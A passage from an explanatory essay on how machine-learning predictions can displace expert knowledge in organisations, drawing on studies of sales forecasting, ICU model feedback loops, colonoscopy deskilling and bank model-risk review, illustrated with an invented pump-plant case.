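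Pachidi and colleagues explain this as a change in the regime of knowing, the rules about what is worth knowing, how to find it out and who may decide. Under the old regime, people at the pump plant valued knowledge of the seal, got it by opening the pump and went to Marta when they disagreed. Under the new one, they value the vibration readings, get them from the dashboard and go to the planner when they disagree.

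A change in what counts as evidence affects many questions at once. If Marta loses an argument with the planner about one pump, she can still win the next. But once the plant accepts only sensor data as evidence, she loses every argument about seals, because no sensor measures them. She can still bring a swollen seal to a meeting, but her colleagues will treat it as an anecdote.

*Addressing the knowledge gap between business managers and data scientists* (Pachidi and Huysman, 2024) describes a clash between data scientists and account managers, who looked after customers. The two groups could not combine their ways of working. The setting seems to be the corporate sales department of a telecommunications company studied in *Crunching the numbers* (Pachidi, 2016), a doctoral thesis. The thesis describes how analysts and the people they were supposed to help disagreed about where knowledge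 comes from, how to obtain it and what justifies a claim. Better communication alone might not have helped, because each side could understand the other's evidence and still think it was the wrong kind.

### How pretending to comply helped the change

The sales staff did not want the new technology, so they pretended to go along with it while avoiding real change. Pachidi and colleagues call this symbolic conformity. The technologists presented the positive side of the technology, which the researchers call symbolic advocacy. The pretence made the advocacy possible, and the advocacy led to more pretence, until the organisation had fully adopted the change that the sales staff were trying to avoid.

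This could happen at the plant. Suppose the mechanics think the new checklist is wrong but don't want a fight. On some solvent pumps, they quietly fit Marta's seal and tick "realign shaft" anyway. The planner sees the ticks, concludes that the mechanics are following his checklist, and tells the managers so. The managers then expect every workshop to use it, which makes it even harder for a mechanic to admit what he has been doing.

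The pretence also distorts the evidence, because each successful secret repair counts in favour of the claim that the mechanics reject. Suppose half of the realigned pumps leak again within three months, compared with 5% of those with the new seal. Out of 100 repairs, the mechanics secretly fit the seal in 40 and realign the shaft in 60. About 32 pumps leak again, two with the new seal and 30 that were realigned. The log contains 100 realignments with a failure rate of 32% and no record of Marta's seal, so realignment appears to fail much less often than its true rate of 50%.

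This example is invented, and the sales staff Pachidi and colleagues studied may have pretended in other ways. But related research also found that records of work can mislead the people who read them. In *Playing the Numbers Game*, Pachidi, Huysman and Berends (2016) studied how people in a telecommunications company used digital systems to make their actions visible to others, and found that this hid things as much as it revealed them.

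The mechanics could have done better by objecting openly. If they had written "new seal" in the log, the planner would have had two repairs to compare. He might also have disciplined them, which is why speaking up is hard. Quiet resistance protects the workers for a while, and it protects some of the pumps, but nobody who can change the checklist finds out that it needs changing.

### Were the predictions any worse?

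The sales study is good evidence that model predictions can replace experts' knowledge, even when the experts resist. Pachidi and colleagues report a change in what the organisation relied on, but they do not report that the predictions were less accurate than the knowledge they replaced, so the study does not establish that wrong claims displaced correct knowledge. They call the change radical and the way it came about ironic, but neither description implies that the change was a mistake.

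The model's predictions could have been more accurate than the salespeople's judgement. A salesperson who has known a customer for ten years may overlook signs that the customer is about to leave, or spend too much time on people she likes. A model that finds patterns in thousands of accounts would correct these mistakes. But it could also lack information she has, such as a quarrel between the customer's managers that will decide the next contract.

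The test suggested earlier for Marta and the pump model would also work for sales forecasts, but it would have to start before staff stop visiting customers, because after that they no longer have the knowledge that the test is meant to compare with the model's forecasts. Once an organisation has switched completely to the model, it can therefore find it very hard to learn whether the old way was better. It may still be able to compare total sales before and after, but prices, products and competitors will have changed too.

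The two cases each support part of the fourth premise, but neither is a complete example of it. The claims in Birmingham were wrong, but it is uncertain whether the AI-derived ones displaced anything. The sales organisation's model did replace what experts knew, though it may or may not have been wrong.

### Two places where experts kept their say

A model's claims do not always displace experts' knowledge. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) describes a two-year observational study of developers who built a machine learning system for choosing job candidates at a large international organisation. The developers set out to exclude experts in hiring from the process, because they expected data to give them better insights than the experts could. But they also needed the system to be relevant to the people who did the hiring. They alternated between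 excluding the experts' knowledge and including it, and the two groups learned from each other. They ended up with a hiring method that combined machine learning with the experts' knowledge.

The developers started with much the same ambition as the planner, which shows that a plan to do without experts does not always succeed. One difference from the sales organisation is that the developers and experts changed the system while it was still being built. An objection at that stage creates some work for the developers, while an objection after the launch also damages somebody's reputation.

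At the pump manufacturer that Herrmann studied, by contrast, service technicians and data analysts turn the model's flags into explicit rules. The analysts can explain which combination of readings triggered a flag, and the technicians can say whether it points to a serious problem or to something rare but harmless. The rule-based software can then display the rule behind any alarm. A technician who disagrees with a rule can see exactly what he disagrees with, which is much harder with the original flag.

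At the pump manufacturer, an investigation can also begin without the model. If a customer reports a problem such as a leaking seal, the team will look into it even if it doesn't show up in the data. Marta can't start an investigation this way at the invented plant, because her evidence counts only as an objection to something the model has already produced.

These two studies have the same gap as the study of the sales organisation. Van den Broek and colleagues explain how the two groups came to combine their knowledge, but not whether this helped them choose better candidates. Herrmann's evidence comes from interviews and group discussions, in which people may describe their teamwork more favourably than an observer would. The studies show that experts can keep their influence over a model's claims, but we don't know how many errors this prevented.

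### Who could contest a claim

The four organisations gave people with rival knowledge very different opportunities to use it.

| Organisation | Who had rival knowledge | How they could contest the claims | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands Police | Dutch police | From outside, after the force had used the claims | False claims stood until journalists, inspectors and MPs investigated |
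| Sales organisation | Sales staff | They avoided an open contest by pretending to comply | The model's predictions took over |
| Hiring project | Hiring experts | They worked with the developers during the building of the system | The organisation combined both kinds of knowledge |
| Pump manufacturer | Service technicians | They examined flags with data analysts before deciding what to do | The team turned its findings into explicit rules |

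In the two cases where experts kept their influence, they met regularly with the people responsible for the model before its claims had become settled. The experts and the people responsible for the model also needed each other. The developers of the hiring system could not make it relevant alone, and the data analysts needed the technicians to tell a fault from a harmless oddity. In contrast, the police needed nothing further from their Dutch colleagues after the video call, so nothing prompted them to send over a draft for checking.

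Four cases cannot prove that these differences caused the outcomes. The organisations do different work, and researchers may have chosen them because something interesting was happening there. Experts who had more power to begin with may have obtained both the meetings and the influence because of it.

Giving experts more say has its own risks. Herrmann also studied a German car manufacturer that was introducing software to predict when its machines would need maintenance. Middle managers considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the system, because they feared that other staff would change the warning thresholds to spare themselves work. The machine operators replied that key users would be too far from the machines to know what a warning meant. Both worries are reasonable, since experts can have an interest in the answer even when they are right, and neutral managers can be wrong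 because they don't know the machines.

People at the car manufacturer discussed an option that would deal with some of this. Staff who work on a machine could change the system's settings straight away, but only as a trial. A team of operators, supervisors and specialists would then check the change against past cases and decide whether to keep it. The managers objected that such informal decisions might be hard to follow. Keeping a written record of each trial would partly solve this problem.

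At the pump plant, this would let Marta resume fitting seals on the solvent pumps without first persuading the planner. In return, she would have to log each one as a trial and accept the new checklist if her pumps leaked just as often.

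## Why errors persist: models learn from them and experts lose practice

The fifth premise is that ordinary correction fails. At the pump plant, the vibration claim can persist even after developers retrain the model on new repair records, because those records can contain the old model's mistakes. Experienced staff who rely on the model can also lose the knowledge they need to notice those mistakes.

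### Predictions that end up in the records

Suppose the mechanics write "misaligned shaft" in the repair log whenever they realign one. The developers then use the log as ground truth to train the next model to diagnose faults. The planner concluded that vibration causes the failures by misreading a chart, but the new model learns this mistake directly from the log, where hundreds of repairs seem to confirm it.

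*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this kind of feedback with the records of 31,269 intensive care patients, using a model that predicted which patients would die. In the simulation, doctors who trusted a wrong prediction of death gave the patient palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient died. The hospital recorded the death accurately, so the next model learned that such patients die, even though treatment would have saved this one. A wrong prediction of survival did not change the record, because that patient would have died with or without treatment.

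When the simulated doctors always followed the model, its false positive rate, the share of survivors it wrongly predicted would die, kept growing as the researchers updated it. The effect was considerably smaller when the doctors were sceptical. A model updated yearly with accurate labels did much better than one trained only on data up to 1997, but it did worse than the old model when its own predictions influenced the labels.

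In one test, the model's false positive rate climbed over repeated updates while its AUC, the usual score, stayed stable. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, and the updated model ranked them in much the same order as before, but its predicted risk of death had become too high for all of them. Training on all the data collected so far slowed the damage because the older records contained correct labels. Retraining on only the past year's data, which earlier research had recommended for keeping up with change, was among the worst methods.

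*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) points out that a hospital cannot detect this feedback in a silent trial, because clinicians don't see the model's predictions and so don't act on them.

The 2022 paper also compared two ways of limiting wrong labels. One model started with a false positive rate of 20%, and the simulation corrected a random half of its errors before they became labels. Another started with a rate of 10%, and all its errors became labels. Both produced about the same number of wrong labels at the first update, but the model with the corrected errors deteriorated considerably less. A stricter cut-off removes only borderline errors, while checking labels at random can also remove some that the model made with high confidence.

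Both papers describe simulations, and the 2022 paper mostly assumes that every false positive becomes a label. Real doctors would overrule some predictions, and some patients would survive anyway.

### When a good model looks wrong

Feedback can also make a model miss real dangers. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Clinicians respond with fluids and drugs, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the prediction looks like a false alarm. If developers retrain the model on these records, they may remove a useful signal. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes this risk as an unsolved problem. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that replacing a risk score that already guides treatment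 leads to miscalibration, where predicted risks no longer match how often the event happens.

Developers in Scotland had to consider this when they built a new version of a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that general practitioners could already see the previous version and might have acted on it.

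A model's measured performance after launch is therefore hard to interpret. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate while its use harms patients, and that a fall in its ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients can be a sign that the model is helping patients.

### Whether the next model is better or worse

A simple calculation shows when errors accumulate. Suppose a plant retrains its diagnostic model every year. Let *e* be the current model's error rate and *s* the share of new labels that staff make with its help. Reviewers correct a share *c* of its errors, which is their catch rate. Staff working without the model make the remaining labels, with an error rate of *h*. Training adds some errors of its own, *b*. The next model's error rate is then

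*b* + *s*(1 − *c*)*e* + (1 − *s*)*h*.

If *b* and *h* are each 5%, a model trained only on labels that people made without it would have an error rate of 10%. Suppose the plant starts with such a model and then makes 80% of its labels with the model's help.

| Catch rate | Error after one update | After three updates | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 19.8% | 30% |
| 25% | 12% | 13.9% | 15% |
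| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 75% | 8% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

If the model, staff and share of model-made labels stay the same, whether the error rate rises or falls depends on how many of the model's errors reviewers catch. Catching half of them cuts the model's error rate from 10% to 5%, the same as for labels that people make alone. If reviewers catch more than half, using the model improves the labels.

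The catch rate has to exceed *b*/(*b* + *h*), whatever the value of *s*. To avoid making things worse, reviewers must catch 71% of the model's errors if staff are wrong in 2% of cases, but only 25% if staff are wrong in 15% of cases. An organisation with better experts can therefore lose more by reviewing a model's labels carelessly.

The rate at which reviewers overrule a model can fall as the model gets worse, so it can mislead managers who use it to track the model's accuracy. If reviewers never change a correct answer, then once the error rates have settled, reviewers who catch 75% of errors overrule the model in 5.6% of cases. Reviewers who catch 25% overrule it in only 3.8%, although the model is wrong twice as often. With no review, nobody overrules the model, and it is wrong in 30% of cases.

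The calculation assumes that each model reproduces every error in its labels, whereas a good model can average out random mistakes and mostly learns the systematic ones. It discards old labels at each update, although keeping them would slow the change. It also adds up the errors as if they never overlapped, and it uses the same catch rate for every kind of case, although reviewers at the plant might catch most errors about motors and none about solvent pumps. The figures illustrate how the quantities interact, not how fast a real model would deteriorate.

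A particular error can also become more common while the overall error rate falls. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes image classifiers that researchers retrained over 90 rounds as the training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images. The models labelled a growing share of images as dogs, and this share grew faster when models had supplied 80% of the labels rather than 50%. Overall accuracy still improved, by 1.6% and 2.4% respectively, because the models had more data. In the same way, a new pump model could be more accurate than the old one on average but less accurate about seals.

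### Assistants that retrieve generated documents

An error can return without any retraining if staff use an assistant that searches the organisation's files. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, software finds passages related to a user's question and adds them to the language model's input. The model then writes an answer based on them, often with citations. The assistant can therefore use a document filed that morning, whether a person or a model wrote it.

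Suppose the planner asks the assistant to turn the new checklist into a training note, and a supervisor has it summarise the month's repairs. Both documents go into the shared folder. A new mechanic then asks why the solvent pumps keep failing, and the search returns the checklist, the training note, the summary and an old report by Marta. The cause given is the shaft in all of them except Marta's report, which gives the seal. The mechanic can check the citations and find them all real, but the three documents that name the shaft rest on one misreading of a chart. Counting them as three independent pieces of evidence would be the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues describe.

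An assistant that stores its own past work can create the same problem. Say it saves "realigned shaft, pump running" when a mechanic closes a job. If the pump leaks twelve weeks later, the entry still records a success. The next time a solvent pump fails, the assistant can retrieve the entry as an example of a repair that worked, unless someone has linked the leak to it.

The recursion describes retrieval only loosely, because one retrieved passage can determine a whole answer. Retrieval can also help correct an error. If Marta files photographs of the swollen seals with a clear explanation, the assistant can use her evidence the same day, whereas a model trained on the repair log would need new examples. But someone at the plant must still know enough to write the correction.

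### When people forget how to repair the model

In *Fading Memories*, Gerlach and Lange (2026) develop a theory of how organisations lose this knowledge. Researchers have traditionally seen technology as a stable place to store what an organisation knows, which is roughly true of software with hand-written rules. Machine learning models are less stable because they depend on past data. Their predictions gradually stop fitting the organisation's current work, a problem called drift, and people have to repair the models.

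*The AI knowledge trap* (2026), a University of Passau press release about the theory, explains the steps using the example of factory quality control. After a model takes over inspections, employees use their own knowledge less. Some forget it, others leave, and new staff never learn as much. Meanwhile, the model goes out of date. To repair it, people have to find new training data, check whether its variables still matter and work out which of its predictions are wrong. These tasks require the knowledge employees have been losing. A poor repair leaves the model less accurate, and people who accept its predictions uncritically pick up its mistakes. They then know even less when the next repair is due.

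Older software is easier to correct when practice changes suddenly, because somebody can update its rules by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* gives the example of a drug safety alert. A machine learning system has no past cases that reflect the new advice, so it may reinforce the old practice. If the pump plant switched to a new solvent, an engineer who understood seals could change a written rule before the first delivery. The model would need to learn from a series of failures that someone had labelled correctly.

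Suppose the catch rate starts at 75% and drops by ten percentage points before each update, while everything else in the recursion stays the same. After five updates, the catch rate is 25% and the model's error rate has risen from 7.5% to 12.7%. Reviewers now overrule the model in 3.2% of cases, down from 5.6%. A manager could easily conclude from this drop that the model has improved and needs fewer reviewers.

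Gerlach and Lange advise organisations to preserve human expertise deliberately while they automate. Their theoretical paper combines earlier findings from organisational research and computer science but has no new data, so it does not show how quickly expertise fades or how many organisations enter this cycle. Repairs might even preserve expertise if they give people regular practice, as the joint investigations at Herrmann's pump manufacturer may do.

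Some evidence supports individual steps. Hannover Messe's *Leveraging AI, Preserving Human Expertise* (2026), an article from the organisers of an industrial trade fair, links the theory to an experiment by Bastani and colleagues. Learners who used generative AI without suitable safeguards did better while they had it, but after losing access they did worse than a group that had never had it. The result supports the idea that new staff may learn less, though it does not concern experts who already have the knowledge.

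### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence about experts comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates have a lower risk of colorectal cancer.

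In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, they used it on some days and not on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

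The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been practising for almost 28 years on average.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

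In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) raises similar concerns. She doubts that statistical adjustment removed all the differences between the patients, and notes that it is unclear from the study whether everyone in the later group was randomly assigned to an examination without AI. The detection rates were also below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply to American doctors.

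Other figures in the study make the result harder to interpret. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

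With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was better than the 22.4% they managed with it off, but no better than their rate before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues think this could mean that randomised trials exaggerate the benefits of AI, because the doctors in their control groups may have lost some of their skill. Zhou replies that this is difficult to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI. Another possible explanation for the 25.3% rate is that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

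*Augmentation or erosion?* classifies the Polish result as a "signal", its term for a finding from a single study or from a design open to confounding. Budzyń and colleagues, who ran the Polish study, later described their work as hypothesis-generating.

A newer trial followed doctors after the AI was gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 13 doctors in Norway who performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. (A polyp is a growth on the bowel wall, and an adenoma is one type.)

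| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between the patients, neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from its results before the AI was introduced. By then, the inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them performed very few examinations in the last phase.

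The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a drop of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. A commentary on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it reassuring, but doctors can improve over three years for other reasons.

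Even if the Polish drop is real, it shows only that doctors found fewer adenomas on their own, not that they missed more of the software's mistakes. In the recursion, a loss of unaided skill raises *h*. With a catch rate of 50%, doubling *h* to 10% raises the model's settled error rate from 10% to only 11.7%. Halving the catch rate instead raises it to 15%. A doctor who has lost skill probably catches fewer of the software's errors too, but neither colonoscopy study measured this.

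### Practice without the model

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing practice at one task is not always harmful. Doctors who spend less effort on spotting growths can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do next. They say the loss becomes dangerous when an organisation doesn't keep the skills it needs for when the software is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling deliberate practice with the software off.

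At the plant, such practice would also produce labels that do not come from the model. If reviewers catch only 25% of the model's errors, reducing the share of model-made labels from 80% to 50% lowers the settled error rate from 15% to 12%. If they catch 75%, the same change raises it from 7.5% to 8.6%. The practice would then make the model slightly worse, but it may still be worthwhile if it keeps the catch rate high.

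Switching the software off may not be enough to preserve skill, however. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still worked without it in almost half of the examinations the study counted, yet their detection rate fell. If they did lose skill, regular work without the software did not prevent it. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually gets no sign of it at the time, whereas the mechanics can open the pump and check.

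## Reviewing a claim before it is accepted

The vibration claim is easiest to stop before the planner puts it in the checklist. After a few months there, it has shaped dozens of repairs, their log entries and perhaps the next model's labels. Proposals for checking a claim before accepting it differ in who does the checking and which of the five premises they target, and some have much better evidence than others.

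### Recording a judgement first

The simplest proposal is for an expert to write down her answer before she sees the model's. This targets the second premise, because she may be slower to adopt a wrong answer once she has committed to her own. It takes a few minutes per case, and she also loses any time the model would have saved by letting her skip easy cases.

Goldberg, Salnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting User Decisions Based on Incorrect Machine Learning Decisions*, played students ten-second clips of songs and asked them to name the artist. The students then heard each clip again, this time with a model's answer shown, and gave a final answer. With a model that was right on two-thirds of the songs, the students' accuracy rose from 77.5% to 83.1%, even though they had started out more accurate than the model. Goldberg and colleagues think that disagreement made the students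 reconsider, and that it helped that the exchange was private and a wrong answer had no consequences.

Every student recorded an answer first, so the experiment cannot show that recording it caused the improvement. Hearing each clip twice might have improved their answers even without a model. The 84 students who started with a perfect score fell to an average of 97.1%. Their scores could only fall or stay the same, but the drop means that some of them gave up correct answers.

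In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 participants each answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, they gave up 94 of their 203 correct answers, or 46%. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, who also answered first, gave up 35%. Committing to an answer doesn't stop people from dropping it, but it may still help. In research that Columbia DBMI describes, people deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first.

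I think the better reason to record a judgement is that the record remains even if the expert changes her mind. If Marta writes "seal" and then accepts "shaft", the plant can later compare both answers with what the mechanics found inside the pump. Without her note, nobody would know she had disagreed. Recording therefore also helps with the fifth premise, because it preserves evidence people need to make a correction.

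### Trying the model in real work

The people who will use a model can also try it on their own cases before adopting it. This targets the first premise by showing where the model is wrong and the expert is right. A test against labels is only as reliable as the labels. This is why the radiology managers in Lebovitz and colleagues' study learned so much from trying five high-scoring tools on their own hospital's patients.

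The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) describes a related practice at banks called back-testing, in which a bank compares a model's forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. At the pump plant, back-testing would show whether the model forecasts failures, but somebody would have to have opened the pumps to know what caused them.

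The plant could run a trial in two stages. In the first, the model makes predictions that nobody sees, and mechanics open the pumps and record what they find. The predictions cannot influence the findings, but the plant doesn't learn how people react to seeing predictions. In the second stage, some crews see the predictions and others don't, and the plant compares their repairs.

Such trials take time. At the plant, deliberately selecting the solvent pumps would cut the number of diagnoses needed from about 900 to about 45, but someone has to suspect the solvent first, as Marta does. Asking experts where they expect a model to fail can make a trial much shorter.

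### Testing an explanation on new cases

The planner's mistake came from an explanation, and testing the model's predictions would not have caught it. He could have treated the explanation as a hypothesis. Before looking at any new pumps, he and Marta would each have written down what they expected to find if they were right, and then looked for cases where their expectations differed. This also targets the first premise.

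The model that highlighted "Chicago" as a sign of a fake review is a good candidate for such a test. A standard set of real and fake reviews, used in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), covers only hotels in Chicago. If a model learned from reviews like these, its developers could try it on reviews of hotels in other cities to see whether the city's name matters there too or the pattern disappears.

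At the plant, Marta says that the seal swells before the pump starts to vibrate. The planner thinks the vibration comes first. To test this, the mechanics should open solvent pumps that have been running for a while but don't vibrate yet. Suppose Marta expects swollen seals in 60% of these pumps, and the planner expects them in 5%. If the mechanics open ten pumps and find four swollen seals, that result is about 115 times as likely under Marta's estimate as under the planner's, even though she expected six.

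The main support for testing an explanation before accepting it is the general logic of experiments. The studies by Spitzer et al. and Bauer et al. looked at how people respond to explanations, not whether people who test them make fewer mistakes. Testing is also harder in some organisations than in others. A plant can take ten pumps out of service to find out whether an explanation is right, but a hospital can't withhold treatment to do so.

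### Telling users where the model fails

Once a trial has found a kind of case that the system handles poorly, developers can warn users when they reach such a case. This warning addresses the second premise.

Cabrera and colleagues tested such warnings with 225 online workers, who sorted hotel reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers plus a notice on certain cases, such as a statement that the AI was 20% accurate on that type of case. The researchers had fixed the AI's answers in advance so that it was right on 95% of ordinary cases, but on only 40% of cases in one weak group and 20% in another.

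On the reviews and the birds, people who saw the notices did better than people working alone. They did not do better on the satellite images, where people were about 90% accurate without help. People who saw the notices did not do significantly better overall on any of the three tasks than people who saw the AI's answers without notices. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

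The notices helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people working alone, and the notices removed this harm. On the fake reviews, the notices made no significant difference to the cases they covered. This is odd, because anyone who reverses a yes-or-no answer that is right 20% of the time will be right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the workers did not know whether to override the AI. A notice at the plant should therefore tell mechanics what to do, such as "check the seal on solvent pumps", instead of only warning them that the model is less reliable on those pumps.

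Similar cues also helped physicians in the later trial with planted errors. Notices are easy to display, but an organisation needs a trial to find the weak spots. It also has to limit the notices to a few important ones, because people start to ignore warnings that appear all the time.

### What EU law asks about automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. The article names automation bias as a particular concern where a system gives information or recommendations to people who then make a decision.

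This duty does not apply yet. It was among the obligations due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed most of them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Systems covered by EU product legislation have until 2 August 2028, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. A maintenance model at an ordinary chemical plant would probably not count as high-risk.

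Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. Planted errors lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had been trained in AI. A provider could also measure how often the people who oversee its system catch errors. Those people need the power to override the system, because otherwise they can't stop the errors they notice.

### Paying people to think independently

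Someone may accept a wrong answer because checking it isn't worth the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that this can be rational even for a person who knows exactly how accurate she and the AI are. Suppose a correct answer earns a mechanic γ, a wrong one costs her β, and working out her own answer takes effort worth λ. Let *P*_H be her chance of being right alone and *P*_AI the AI's chance. She does at least as well by accepting the AI's answer whenever

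*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H − λ/(γ + β).

If γ + β is £100 and λ is £10, she should accept the AI's answer even when she is up to ten percentage points more accurate than the AI. An employer can remove this distortion by paying her a bonus of λ/*P*_H for each correct answer she works out herself. If she is right 80% of the time (*P*_H = 0.8), the bonus is £12.50.

Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses on 180 online workers, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, a worker saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image alone. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p for every correct answer, plus a flat bonus of 3p if they had solved it themselves. A third also earned 3p, but their bonus was 6p and was available only when the AI's confidence was low.

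| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The targeted bonus helped most where people were better than the AI, which is where displacement does harm. Some workers gamed the flat bonus by choosing to solve an image themselves and then entering the AI's answer. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images gives about 15 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16 with no bonus and 17 with the flat one. An employer would prefer the targeted bonus only if it cared more about avoiding mistakes than about speed.

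The evidence is also weaker than the paper's very small p-values suggest. The overall gain was about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is usually impossible to distinguish from chance with 60 people per group. Even on the images where people beat the AI, the gain was only a quarter of a standard deviation.

The targeted bonus addresses the second premise, but it depends on the AI having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues found a model whose confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. If the pump model is confident about solvent pumps, the plant would pay Marta nothing extra for the cases where it most needs her. The plant could instead pay for independent diagnoses of a random sample of pumps. Holstein and colleagues add that bonuses are harder to use where staff earn fixed salaries or results take a long time to appear, and both are true of pump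 maintenance.

### Reviewers with the power to block

The planner can ignore the evidence that any of these processes produces. Giving an independent reviewer the power to stop a claim targets the fourth premise, because a claim no longer gains authority just by reaching the checklist.

The best-known version of this kind of review comes from US banking. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued a letter known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", in which objective and informed people analyse a model critically and can get it changed. Reviewers need incentives, competence and influence to do this. The people who validate a model should generally not have built it or use it, and they should have no stake in whether it passes.

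The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It keeps the principle of effective challenge, and challengers still need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, it should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting the model's use.

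In other respects, the new guidance is looser. It mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets and lets them decide how often to carry out reviews, whereas the old letter called for at least one a year. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it does not cover a bank's use of a language model to draft a report.

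The OCC has since published a framework on those systems for its own examiners, dated 4 November 2026. It creates no new requirements for banks, but suggests that uses with more serious consequences may need more direct human oversight and more independent validation (OCC, 2026). Examiners may consider whether the people overseeing a system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

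Both versions of the Federal Reserve guidance state that a sound model can still do harm if people misuse it, and this applies to the pump plant. The plant's model forecasts failures well and would probably pass a technical validation, but the planner misused its explanation. A reviewer therefore has to examine the claim the planner wants to put in the checklist as well as the model.

An independent reviewer needs a salary and knowledge of the subject, and the review causes some delay. The safety group in Birmingham was formally independent of the police, but it relied on what the police told it. It is also hard to judge how well effective challenge works, because the Federal Reserve letters describe good practice without reporting how many errors challengers catch.

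### When two reviewers are not independent

A second reviewer seems to add a lot of protection. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of wrong claims, and either can block a claim. If their misses are independent, a wrong claim has a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of getting past both.

Now suppose the second reviewer is busy and simply agrees with the first in half of the cases, chosen at random. When the first reviewer misses an error, the second also misses it half the time by deferring, and 30% of the rest of the time by her own mistake. Together they miss

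0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 19.5%.

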